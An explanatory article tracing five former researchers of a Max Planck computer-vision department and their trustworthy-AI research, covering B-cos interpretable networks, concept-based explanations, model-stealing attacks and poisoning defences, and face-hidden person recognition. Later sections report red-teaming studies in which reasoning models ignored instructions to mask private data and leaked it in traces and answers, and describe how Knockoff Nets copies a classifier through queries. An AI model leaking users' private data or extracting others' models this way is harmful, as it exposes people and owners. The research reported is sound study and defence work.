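# Former researchers of Bernt Schiele's department at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and their work on trustworthy AI

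## The department and where its researchers went

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics is a computer science research institute in Saarbrücken, Germany. It dates from 1990 and belongs to the Max Planck Society, which runs basic research institutes across the country. One of its six departments, Computer Vision and Machine Learning, works mainly on computer vision, the extraction of information from images and video. David Stutz, Seong Joon Oh, Zeynep Akata, Mario Fritz and Moritz Böhle studied or worked there, did research on what the field now calls trustworthy AI, and then took posts elsewhere.

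The label covers work on robustness, interpretability, privacy and security. In the abstract for *Scalable trustworthy AI* (2022), a NAVER LABS Europe seminar talk, Oh wrote that most machine learning research is concerned only with "what", whether a model gets the task done, while these areas share a concern with "how", whether it does the task in the right way. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them can score well on a test and still fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

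### A vision department that took up machine learning

The institute created the department in 2010 by appointing Bernt Schiele, who is still its director, as the Saarland Informatics Campus notes in *Research Funding in the Millions*. It was first called Computer Vision and Multimodal Computing, where "multimodal" means combining several kinds of input, such as images, sound and text. The department explains why it later changed its name in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Sixteenth Biennial Scientific Report*, which covers March 2021 to March 2023. Multimodal computing had become less of a focus over the years, while machine learning, always part of the research, had become much more important.

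Even so, the department worked mainly on computer vision. In those two years its members placed 64 papers at the three major computer vision conferences and 19 at the major machine learning ones. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists sixteen topics for the department on its web page *Research*, most of them subjects such as human pose estimation, video segmentation and object recognition. Only two, adversarial robustness and visual privacy, clearly belong to trustworthy AI. The list probably understates the department's work in that area, since it omits interpretability, which the biennial report puts first among three highlighted topics of Schiele's own subgroup (the others are 3D scene understanding and robustness). At the time of the report the department had six group leaders, six postdocs and 28 doctoral students. Their successes included winning a competition to predict the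 motion of traffic for self-driving cars.

### Some basic concepts

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Given a photograph x that a classifier labels correctly, the attacker searches for a change δ, too small to matter to a person, that makes the classifier give x + δ a different label. A common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors because an attacker searches for them, so a model that is right on 95 of 100 ordinary photographs may be wrong on nearly all of them once an attacker has altered each one. The usual defence, *adversarial training*, is to train the model on such examples. The department's work on robustness also covers problems that no attacker causes. Dengxin Dai's group there studied how fog, rain and snow affect the perception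 systems of autonomous cars.

*Attribution* means explaining a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. If a very simple model estimates a house's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results, each product is that feature's contribution to the price. A deep neural network has no such fixed weights from input to output, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, and researchers have proposed many competing ways to assign the scores.

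Most of these methods give a *post-hoc explanation*, one computed for a finished model that was not designed to be explained. Such an explanation may look sensible but misdescribe the model. In *B-cosification* (2024), a paper from the department, Arya, Rao and colleagues note that earlier studies have often found post-hoc attributions unfaithful in this way. The alternative is an *inherently interpretable model*, whose own computation supplies the explanation.

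*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 images, it should get about 80 of them right. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right only six times in ten is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to act on a model's answer or ask a human instead.

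### Five people with different ties

The five researchers had different ties to the department. Stutz, Oh and Böhle wrote their doctoral theses there. Akata joined after completing a doctorate, and Fritz ran a research group and supervised theses.

Stutz had been a master's student at another Max Planck site, in Tübingen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *David Stutz* page. The publications on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *David Stutz* page begin in 2018 with two papers on completing 3D shapes from partial data such as laser scans, an ordinary vision problem. Adversarial robustness first appears in 2019 and is the main topic from then until a 2022 thesis on robustness and uncertainty estimation. By March 2023 the institute listed DeepMind as Stutz's destination. That August, Google DeepMind (2023) credited Stutz as one of the main contributors to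 SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated images. In October 2025, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) listed Stutz as a core contributor, still at Google DeepMind.

Oh earned two mathematics degrees at Cambridge before starting in Saarbrücken in 2014. Oh's thesis, finished in 2018, was on the privacy and security implications of computer vision and machine learning, and Oh names Schiele and Fritz as its supervisors in *Seong Joon Oh*. Oh then spent three and a half years as a research scientist at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER. In 2022 Oh set up a group on "scalable trustworthy AI" at the University of Tübingen and spent four years there as a professor. Oh is now an associate professor at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, and still leads the group. Oh's personal homepage, also titled *Seong Joon Oh*, dates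 the move to 2026.

Akata has worked at the most places. She took her doctorate in Grenoble with Cordelia Schmid in 2014, according to the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning's *Zeynep Akata*, and came to Saarbrücken the same year as a postdoc with Schiele. Until 2016 she held a Lise Meitner fellowship, which the Max Planck institute awards to women at postdoctoral level. Her postdoc ended in 2017 and overlapped with a stay at the University of California, Berkeley, with Trevor Darrell (2016–17). She was then an assistant professor in Amsterdam, working with Max Welling, until 2019, and a full professor in Tübingen until 2023. She stayed connected with Schiele's department throughout those years by leading a group at the Max Planck institute, which the institute's biennial report describes as affiliated and partly funded by the institute. Since 2024 she has been a professor at the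 Technical University of Munich, as TUM's *Prof. Dr. Zeynep Akata* confirms, and director of the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at the research centre Helmholtz Munich.

Fritz was a senior researcher at the institute from 2011 to 2018, after a doctorate at TU Darmstadt and two years as a postdoc at UC Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute. Schiele had also worked in Darmstadt, so the two may well have known each other before the department existed. In 2018 Fritz joined the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, one of the Max Planck Institute's partners on the Saarbrücken computer science campus. He has also been a professor at Saarland University since 2019. CISPA lists him as current faculty, with papers from 2026, and as coordinator of ELSA, a European research network on secure and safe AI.

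Böhle studied physics and then computational neuroscience in Berlin, finishing the master's degree in 2019. A homepage from the doctoral years, *Moritz Böhle*, lists Schiele and Fritz as advisers and interpretable deep learning as the subject. The dates show that Fritz had already left the institute and must have co-supervised the thesis from CISPA. The best-known product of the doctorate is the B-cos networks, a family of inherently interpretable image classifiers. Böhle now works at Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that publishes its models and research openly, and has moved to problems other than explaining a model's decisions. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) is about more efficient ways to feed images and video into language models. *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, October 2026), with Böhle as last author, presents a model that controls robots from camera images and written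 instructions.

### A selection from a larger group

The five researchers followed here are a selection, and their careers are not typical of the department. The institute's biennial report lists fourteen departing or recently departed members and their destinations. Five of the fourteen had offers of faculty positions, four at Nanjing, Hong Kong, Siegen and Mannheim, and the fifth at both Tübingen and Luxembourg. Others took postdoctoral posts at Tübingen, Johns Hopkins and ETH Zurich, or joined Meta, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Blindspot Solutions. Of the five followed here, only Stutz is on the list. Oh and Fritz had left years earlier, Akata still had her affiliated group, and Böhle had apparently not yet left.

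Many of the others worked on quite different topics. Bharat Bhatnagar, who went to Meta, helped build a dataset of people handling objects in 3D, Gerard Pons-Moll models digital humans, and Paul Swoboda develops algorithms for combinatorial optimisation. The five were also not the only researchers in the department to work on trustworthiness. Margret Keuper, who led another of the affiliated groups, studied adversarial robustness directly.

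### What a career record can settle

Records of this kind can establish who worked where, when, with whom and under what title, but not that the department caused what its members did later. There are particular reasons for caution in this case.

These five researchers come to notice because they worked on trustworthy AI, and looking back from a shared outcome for a common origin will always turn one up. Their career success doesn't show the department's influence either. By early 2023, 75 of the 76 senior researchers who had left the institute had accepted tenured or tenure-track posts, so Fritz's move to a faculty position was typical for his rank. Twelve of the fifteen Lise Meitner fellows who had left had become professors. These figures are consistent both with excellent training and with hiring people who would have done well anywhere.

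Researchers also bring existing interests to a department. In 2019, apparently before joining, Böhle and colleagues from outside the department published a paper that used layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of post-hoc attribution, to explain how a neural network classifies brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Stutz, by contrast, turned from 3D shapes to adversarial examples during the doctorate. The department deserves only part of the credit for that change, because adversarial examples were a very active subject in the wider field by 2019.

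These researchers had other mentors too. Akata trained under Schmid before she met Schiele, and worked with Darrell and Welling soon afterwards. Tübingen appears in these careers almost as often as Saarbrücken. Stutz studied there, and Akata and Oh both held chairs there, overlapping for about two years. For Oh and Böhle, "the department" partly means Fritz, who left it himself and also helped train the others.

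### Three traces of influence

If careers alone cannot settle the question, the work itself may leave better evidence. Three things are worth looking for.

Continued co-authorship with Schiele or others in the department is easy to check but just as easy to misread as a lasting tie, because papers come out long after the work is done. Arya and colleagues list Böhle at both the Saarbrücken institute and Kyutai, with Schiele as last author, but according to a footnote Böhle did the work while still in Saarbrücken. Two papers on vision transformers that the department lists for Stutz appeared in 2023, after the institute had recorded the move to DeepMind, and they too may report earlier work. TUM lists five key publications for Akata. Schiele co-wrote the three from 2016, 2018 and 2019, but not the two latest, from 2023 and 2024. The 2018 and 2019 papers came out after Akata's postdoc, but she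 was leading the affiliated group by then and had not really left.

Reuse of a method or result is stronger evidence. Later work counts as reuse if it takes something specific from Saarbrücken, such as an algorithm, a dataset or an experimental finding, and would have had to be different without it. A shared topic or vocabulary is not enough. For example, the institute writes in its biennial report that it wants models to be "right for the right reasons", which sounds much like Oh's "how", but Arya and colleagues use the same phrase for a whole line of earlier papers, so Oh could have picked up the idea almost anywhere. Failing to find reuse does not rule out influence, though, because a student can pick up a supervisor's taste in problems, or habit of distrusting a good test score, without citing the supervisor's work.

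The last trace of the department is in the students its former researchers train, who carry on its approach. Akata's institute lists 22 doctoral students whom she has supervised or co-supervised. She supervised Yongqin Xian jointly with Schiele from 2016 to 2020, and Xian is a co-author on two of the three key publications that Akata shares with Schiele. Another student, Stephan Alaniz, divided his doctorate between Tübingen and the Saarbrücken institute. These are real links to the department, but the list also includes one student shared with Schmid, one with Darrell and one with Welling, so by this measure Schiele's connection is no stronger than theirs.

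## Model designs and explanation methods: Moritz Böhle and Zeynep Akata

Böhle's B-cos networks explain decisions by attribution, and others in the department have kept extending them since Böhle left. Akata has mostly worked on explanations in words, or in concepts that people already have words for. B-cos explanations match the model's computation exactly, though they may mean little to the person looking at them. An explanation in words is easy to read but may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

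### How a B-cos network works

A neural network consists of many small units. An ordinary unit multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results. That sum equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, ‖w‖ the length of the weight vector, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction (1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles). Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of w at 1 and raise the size of the cosine to a power B:

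output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

At B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. Suppose an input has length 1, and its cosine with the weights of one unit is 0.9 and with those of another is 0.3. The units output 0.9 and 0.3 at B = 1 but 0.81 and 0.09 at B = 2, so the better-aligned unit's output goes from three times the other's to nine times.

The explanation comes from rewriting the formula as the ordinary weighted sum times a scaling factor, |cos(x, w)|^(B−1). In the example both are 0.9, which gives the output 0.81. The scaling factor is fixed for a given input, so here the unit acts like a linear unit with weights 0.9w. Every unit in every layer is linear in this sense, and a chain of linear maps can be multiplied into one, so for each input the whole network equals a single matrix W(x) times x. Multiplying the "dog" row of W(x) with the image, pixel by pixel, gives each pixel's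 contribution to the "dog" score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly. A house-price model with fixed weights works the same way, except that here the weights change with every image.

This exactness was not new, since networks with the common ReLU activation also reduce to a linear map for each input. But people can rarely make sense of those maps, and the maps do badly in tests of explanation quality. B-cos networks differ because B affects training. A B-cos unit can never output more than ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class, and a larger B strengthens this effect. As a result, the rows of W(x) look like the objects when displayed as images.

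To keep all this intact, Böhle and colleagues also had to remove batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling, which are standard parts of image classifiers. They coded each pixel with six numbers: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these, because with only the first three a black pixel is all zeros and can't contribute to the output.

### Localisation and accuracy

Böhle and colleagues scored the explanations with the grid pointing game. They tiled nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and computed an explanation for each class. The score is the share of positive contributions that falls in the correct cell, so an explanation spread evenly over the grid would score one ninth. On 500 grids, the B-cos explanations came close to a perfect score and beat every post-hoc method they tried on the same networks. The grids contained only images that the networks classified correctly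 and with high confidence, so the test gives little evidence of how good the explanations are when a model is wrong or unsure.

The cost in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, was small:

| Network | Conventional (%) | B-cos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

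The conventional figures come from publicly available models with their own training recipes, so a difference of a point either way doesn't mean much. Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet up to 74.4 per cent. Speed was a bigger drawback, since training and running a B-cos network took up to 60 per cent longer. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent.

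### Converting existing models

The networks of 2022 had to be trained from scratch, which is hardly practical for models that have learned from billions of images. Most such models are also vision transformers, which the first paper left for later. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the approach to them. This was fairly natural, because a transformer's attention layers already act as linear maps that depend on the input and could stay unchanged.

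Arya and colleagues, with Böhle as a joint first author, then found a way to convert an already trained model. They replace its linear layers with B-cos layers that start from the trained weights, and set B to 2. They also remove every bias term, a constant that a unit adds regardless of the input, because it cannot be attributed to any pixel. Then they briefly retrain the model on its original task. This "B-cosification" worked well on convolutional networks, the older design for image models. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) reported in *Align Once to Explain*, the department's follow-up, that on vision transformers it sometimes did worse than training from scratch.

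Maser and colleagues freeze the original model as a "teacher", make a B-cos copy as a "student", and train the student on unlabelled images until its internal features point in the same directions as the teacher's. They compare the two models' features at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network, and at the final summary of the image. In their main results, a simple classifier on top of SigLIP2, a Google model that matches images with text, reached 84.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the original features, 83.7 with the student's and 75.8 after ordinary B-cosification. The original model was trained on some ten billion images, but converting it with only 150,000 kept accuracy within about a percentage point of the original.

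The size of the improvement over B-cosification is less certain than its direction. For a transformer trained on labelled images, the gain is 9.2 percentage points in the main results but 3.5 in the appendix, mostly because B-cosification does much better in the appendix (77.7 per cent, against 71.8 in the main results).

The appendix to *Align Once to Explain* reports localisation scores of 78 to 83 per cent for the student models on 2 × 2 grids, compared with 48 to 65 per cent for the best post-hoc method on the original models. Some of that difference comes from the models rather than the explanation method. When the team applied ordinary post-hoc methods to a converted model, several of their scores rose by up to about 30 per cent and came surprisingly close to the built-in explanation's. Converted models may rely more on the objects themselves, which would make any explanation of them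 look better.

Others have extended the method beyond photographs. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) adapts it to networks that process graphs. *B-cos LM* (2025), by Wang, Rao and colleagues at Saarland University and the Max Planck institute, applies it to language; Böhle is not an author. The team converted BERT and two similar models, which are small by current standards and classify text rather than generate it. Accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews. To test the explanations, the team masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. The drop averaged 14.6 points more with B-cos explanations than with the strongest post-hoc methods on the unconverted model. That comparison again involves two different models. On the converted model alone, B-cos explanations led the best post-hoc method by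 5 to 15 points, depending on the dataset.

Wang and colleagues also found that conversion can make a model worse in a way that accuracy figures don't show. In their hate-speech data, 49 per cent of the test posts containing the word "black" carried a positive label. The conventional model flagged 53 per cent of these posts, while the B-cos model flagged 57 per cent at B = 1.5 and 74 per cent at B = 2.5. A higher B pushes the model harder towards alignment, which makes it rely on fewer words, including some of the wrong ones. They argue that faithful explanations make this kind of bias easier to find, which is plausible, but they left testing it to future work.

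Böhle did not co-author the most recent of these papers. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Moritz Böhle (PhD Student)* page lists joint work with the department up to a 2025 conference paper on improving post-hoc explanations. At Kyutai, Royer, Böhle and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Speech Models*, enabled the laboratory's speech model, Moshi, to talk about images and added a gate that helps it switch between the picture and unrelated conversation. In CASA, Böhle and colleagues found that cross-attention, a more efficient way to connect images to a language model, performs much closer to the usual method than earlier studies had reported. None of the papers on Kyutai's *Papers* page continues the B-cos work.

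### Explanations in words and concepts

Akata began working on verbal explanation as a postdoc. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Lisa Anne Hendricks, Akata, Schiele, Darrell and others built a system that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence giving the reasons, such as beak colour or neck length. They trained the sentence generator on human-written descriptions. They also rewarded it when another model could identify the species from the sentence alone, which discouraged statements that are true of almost any bird.

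That training does not tie the sentence to the features the classifier used. The system might mention a red eye because birds of that species have red eyes, even if the classifier had relied on the water in the background. The paper acknowledged this and distinguished *introspection*, an account of how a model reached its output, from *justification*, an account of how the visible evidence fits the output. It chose justification as more useful to non-experts. That choice is reasonable for someone learning to identify birds, but much less so for someone checking whether a classifier is safe to use.

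CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of each class. Researchers had found that descriptions written by a language model ("a waffle, which has a round shape") improve its accuracy. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Karsten Roth, Akata and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words and characters and got comparable gains. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the descriptions said, so the best-matching descriptions may not explain the model's classification.

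A more recent approach looks for concepts inside the model. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite this list as a much longer one with only a few active entries, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. The aim is for each entry to stand for one thing. Pach, Karthik and Bouniot tested this on CLIP and similar models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper with Akata as senior author. They measured how similar the images that activate an entry are to one another, and used a large user study to check that the measure agrees with human judgement. By this measure, the new entries were much more consistent than the model's own, especially when the list was long and few entries were active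 at once.

Pach and colleagues then changed individual entries inside the vision part of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. This changed what LLaVA wrote, even though the language model itself was unaltered. The intervention is the best evidence from concept-based work that its explanations are more than merely plausible, because it shows that a concept affects the output. It is still weaker than the B-cos guarantee, because showing that a concept can influence an answer doesn't establish how much it contributed to a particular one, and the autoencoder only approximates the features it replaces.

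Böhle and the department have also moved in this direction. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which Böhle co-wrote, automatically finds concepts in a model and then names them. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Publications* page for 2026 lists ELUDe, a method that needs no training and splits a vision model's features into more interpretable parts while guaranteeing that the model's outputs stay the same. ELUDe is meant to combine readable concepts with the exactness of B-cos.

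### Certified Circuits

Another problem is that explanations of a model's internal parts can change with the examples used to find them. A *circuit* is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. To find one, researchers run a search algorithm on a set of crocodile images. A slightly different set may produce a different circuit, which would make it unclear whether either circuit shows how the network recognises crocodiles in general or only reflects the images used.

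*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the department and CISPA including Schiele and Fritz, addresses this with a method that can be applied to any such search algorithm. The method runs the search on many random subsamples of the images and measures how consistently each component turns up. Adding or removing a few images can affect only a limited share of the subsamples, so if the runs agree clearly enough on a component, the method can prove that adding or removing up to a certain number of images would not reverse the decision to include it or leave it out. Where the runs don't agree clearly enough, the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

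For the "African crocodile" class, the certified circuit kept neurons that respond to teeth, dropped ones that respond to birds, and reached 94 per cent accuracy. Across the experiments, certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than the baselines and had up to 80 per cent fewer components. An earlier version of the abstract gave these maximums as 91 and 45 per cent. Certified circuits also performed better than the baselines on images unlike those used to find them.

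The proof covers only stability. If every crocodile photograph in the set shows a river bank, a neuron that detects river banks could easily pass the test. The certificate also does not establish what a component means, so a person still has to look at a neuron and decide that it stands for "teeth".

### Do people understand the explanations?

Even for B-cos networks, "faithful" means something narrower than a user might assume. The contributions correctly divide up the score for one input, but they don't predict how the network would respond to another. For example, a single unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs 1 for the input (0.6, 0.8), with the first feature contributing 0.36 and the second 0.64. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.49 rather than 0.36, because the input no longer matches the weights as well, which also reduces the second feature's contribution.

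For this reason, researchers still have to test B-cos explanations by experiment. A test in the appendix to *Align Once to Explain* removes the highest-ranked blocks of an image and records how fast the model's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster with the built-in explanations than with two leading post-hoc methods. On SigLIP2, however, LIME did best. LIME is an older post-hoc method that hides parts of an image and measures the effect, so this test probably suits it.

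In a study reported in the same appendix, 41 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each saw 50 images with the model's prediction and two explanations, and chose the explanation that better helped them understand the prediction. The B-cos explanation had an estimated 63.5 per cent chance of being chosen over integrated gradients, its closest rival, and an 85.3 per cent chance over LIME, which came last. This study used a different model, DINOv3, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of the faithfulness test. Still, LIME did best in that test and worst with users, which suggests that an explanation's faithfulness should not be treated as evidence that it helps users, or the reverse.

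Wang and colleagues had five annotators rate explanations of 50 texts from 1 to 5 for how well they understood the explanations and how much they agreed with them. The B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than those from three post-hoc methods on both measures. However, the annotators were students of computer science or computational linguistics, and agreement is a questionable measure of an explanation's quality. If a model reaches its answer for a bad reason, a good explanation should show something that people disagree with. *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (2024) reports a blinded study in which medical experts ranked a B-cos transformer above an ordinary one. Experienced bird watchers also preferred the verbal explanations of 2016 to those of simpler systems.

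All of these studies asked people what they liked or found clear, but none asked them to predict what the model would do next or to notice when it was wrong. In *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues did test whether people could notice a model's errors, with nearly 1,000 participants and four other visual explanation methods, some of them built into the model as B-cos explanations are. Participants tended to trust a prediction once they had seen an explanation for it, even if the prediction was wrong, and they had trouble telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

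Böhle and colleagues can answer that their explanations also serve developers, who have more time and know what to look for. In the 2022 paper, they found that several neurons in their network responded mainly to watermarks, which can reveal the class if only some classes of photographs carry them. This use doesn't require an ordinary user to understand the picture, but it does require an expert who recognises a watermark as a bad reason. A picture also shows only what is there. *What is Missing?*, another 2026 paper on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics list, finds that neurons commonly respond to the absence of something, and that standard attribution methods struggle to reveal this. A written explanation can easily state an absence if the system that writes it has a way to find out.

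## Tests that expose failures: Seong Joon Oh and Mario Fritz

Oh and Fritz have mostly studied trustworthiness by trying to make systems fail. They set up situations in which a model might leak private data, misread an image or follow instructions from the wrong person, and then measure what happens. These tests can prove that a failure occurs under the stated conditions, but they rarely show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because researchers tend to pick conditions that make failure likely.

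### What photographs and models give away

In Saarbrücken, Oh and Fritz studied what people reveal unintentionally. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016), Oh, Benenson, Fritz and Schiele tested whether hiding someone's face in a photograph keeps that person anonymous.

The team used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with about 600 people in the test set. The system had an average of up to ten name-tagged photographs of each person and had to name the same people in untagged ones. It used the head, body and background. It also compared people within an album, so that a visible face in one picture could help identify someone whose face was hidden in another. The team blurred the heads or covered them with black or white boxes, and trained the system on images altered in the same way.

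| Condition | Correct, same event (%) | Correct, different events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads visible, 10 tagged photographs per person | 86.4 | 51.1 |
| Heads visible, 1.25 tagged photographs per person | 56.8 | 31.9 |
| All heads blacked out, 10 tagged photographs per person | 71.3 | 23.9 |

Always guessing the most common person would have been right less than 1 per cent of the time within an event and about 2 per cent across events. Blurring gave less protection than a solid box. A black box over the head gave little protection within a single event, because people keep the same clothes on. Oh and colleagues concluded that having no tagged photographs from the same event protects a user better than blacking out every head.

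The results are dated because they come from neural networks that were already a few years old in 2016. The test was easier than a real search in that the system had tagged photographs of everyone it had to name, whereas a real search might have to pick one person out of millions. But the system also ignored dates, locations and comments, which made the test harder. The team thought it "very probable" that similar undisclosed systems were already operating online, but the experiment gave no evidence of that.

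Oh also studied what outsiders can learn about a black-box model, which they can query but not inspect. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues trained a second model to predict a classifier's hidden properties, such as its architecture, from its outputs alone.

Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, then in the department, went further and copied the model's behaviour. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent images to a "victim" classifier, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained their own network to give the same answers. The images didn't have to resemble the victim's training data, and the copy could have a different architecture. They made a reasonable copy of an image analysis service for as little as $30.

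*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-examination of the attack, lists the favourable conditions it depended on: the service returns its full list of probabilities, and the attacker has plenty of computing power and starts from a publicly available trained model. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that the attack worked well in later tests provided both the victim model and the copy started from pre-trained networks. The $30 copy proves that theft was affordable in 2019, but it is not evidence that anyone was stealing models.

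Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz then designed a defence, described in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). A copy learns by adjusting its weights in whatever direction brings its probabilities closer to the victim's. The defence slightly changes the victim's probabilities to make this direction as wrong as possible. It raised the attacker's error rate by up to 85 times, with little effect on honest users. That maximum is less impressive than it sounds because it suggests a very easy task. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the undefended copy must have been wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time.

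Some attackers record only the model's top answer, so changes to the other probabilities don't affect them. To stop them, the defence has to change some top answers too, which lowers accuracy. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a study of such an attack, the defended model's accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.5 per cent at the stronger of two settings. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) built on the poisoning approach and pushed the attacker's training further off course. Researchers still use the original attack as a standard test, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

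### Progress that disappeared under a fair comparison

At NAVER AI Lab, Oh helped to test a research field's claims. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), by Junsuk Choe, Oh, Akata and others, concerns models that learn to locate an object in an image from labels that name the object but not its position. This saves people from outlining objects by hand. The standard method, class activation mapping, dates from 2016, and a series of later papers had reported improvements on it.

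Choe and colleagues pointed out that these papers had used object locations after all. Each method has settings, such as how strongly a region must respond to count as part of the object, and researchers had chosen them by checking results against the true locations. Some location information is necessary. If ducks nearly always appear on water, a model can't learn from image labels alone that the water isn't part of the duck. But the comparisons were unfair because the methods had received different amounts of this information and had been tuned on the same images used for the final score.

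The team therefore gave every method the same small set of images with known locations, separate from the test images, and used it only to choose the settings. Under these rules, five recent methods were not much better than the 2016 method. A simple model trained directly on the small set did better than all of them. This result is stronger than most in this section because the claim being tested was about benchmark scores, so the researchers didn't have to assume anything about ordinary use.

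### Private data in a model's reasoning

Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, wants to find out when and why models fail, especially in conditions that differ from their training, and to develop remedies that work widely and at large scale. Oh also wants to find low-cost ways to obtain the human guidance that models need. One project records actions that people already perform while labeling images, such as mouse movements and corrections, and uses them as additional training data.

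Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), with Oh as a senior author, tests whether this trace is internal and therefore safe, as people often assume. The study covered 13 openly available language models, most of them reasoning models. Each prompt in the main test contained an invented user's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant, and a question about one item in the profile, such as the user's age. The model had to decide whether sharing the item was appropriate. Combining 20 profiles, 26 items and eight scenarios produced 4,160 prompts. The models were also instructed to use placeholders for private data while reasoning.

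The eight reasoning models rarely used placeholders as instructed. The best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 5 per cent of its traces. Between 19 and 78 per cent of traces, depending on the model, contained real private data. Hidden reasoning also appeared in the answer in 5.6 per cent of cases on average, and in 26.4 per cent for the worst model. In 24.7 per cent of cases, a simple attack on the trace revealed at least one item that a similar attack on the prompt had missed.

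When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 175, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. A test of the answers alone would have shown only the improvement. The team also tried replacing private data in the trace with placeholders before the model answered. This raised the privacy score by 3.1 points on average, but the share of appropriate items that the models disclosed fell by 8.1 points.

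The design of the test probably inflates the rates for the traces. Every prompt asks about a particular item, and in about three quarters of the leaking traces that the team examined by hand, the model had just recalled one such item. A model would probably bring up the user's age less often in a task that never mentions it. The team also ran a more realistic test in simulated websites, but based most of its analysis on the simpler prompts because the realistic ones took too much computing time.

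The basic finding has held up on newer models and different data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people. In 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. For one model, Qwen3 8B, turning on reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies then leaked information in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

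### Familiar things in new combinations

A model that has seen many red cups and blue plates should recognise a blue cup. This ability is called compositional generalisation, and image models often lack it. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what structure a model's internal representation must have for the model to generalise in this way.

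The kind of model they studied turns an image into a list of numbers, z, from which simple classifiers read off each concept, such as colour or shape. They required that classifiers trained on some combinations work on all of them, and that training on a different suitable selection leave the predictions unchanged. For concepts with two values each and a standard training method, they proved that z must then be a sum with one term per concept:

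z = u₁(colour) + u₂(shape) + …

Changing the colour therefore shifts z by the same amount in the same direction whatever the shape, and the colour direction must be at right angles to the shape direction. The model needs only 60 vectors to represent the million combinations of six concepts with ten values each.

The representations of existing models only partly fit this sum. Uselis and colleagues tested several model families, including CLIP and DINO, on three sets of images with systematically varied attributes. They trained classifiers on a tenth of the attribute combinations and tested them on another tenth. The sum explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the models' representations, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models that fitted the sum better also recognised more of the unseen combinations.

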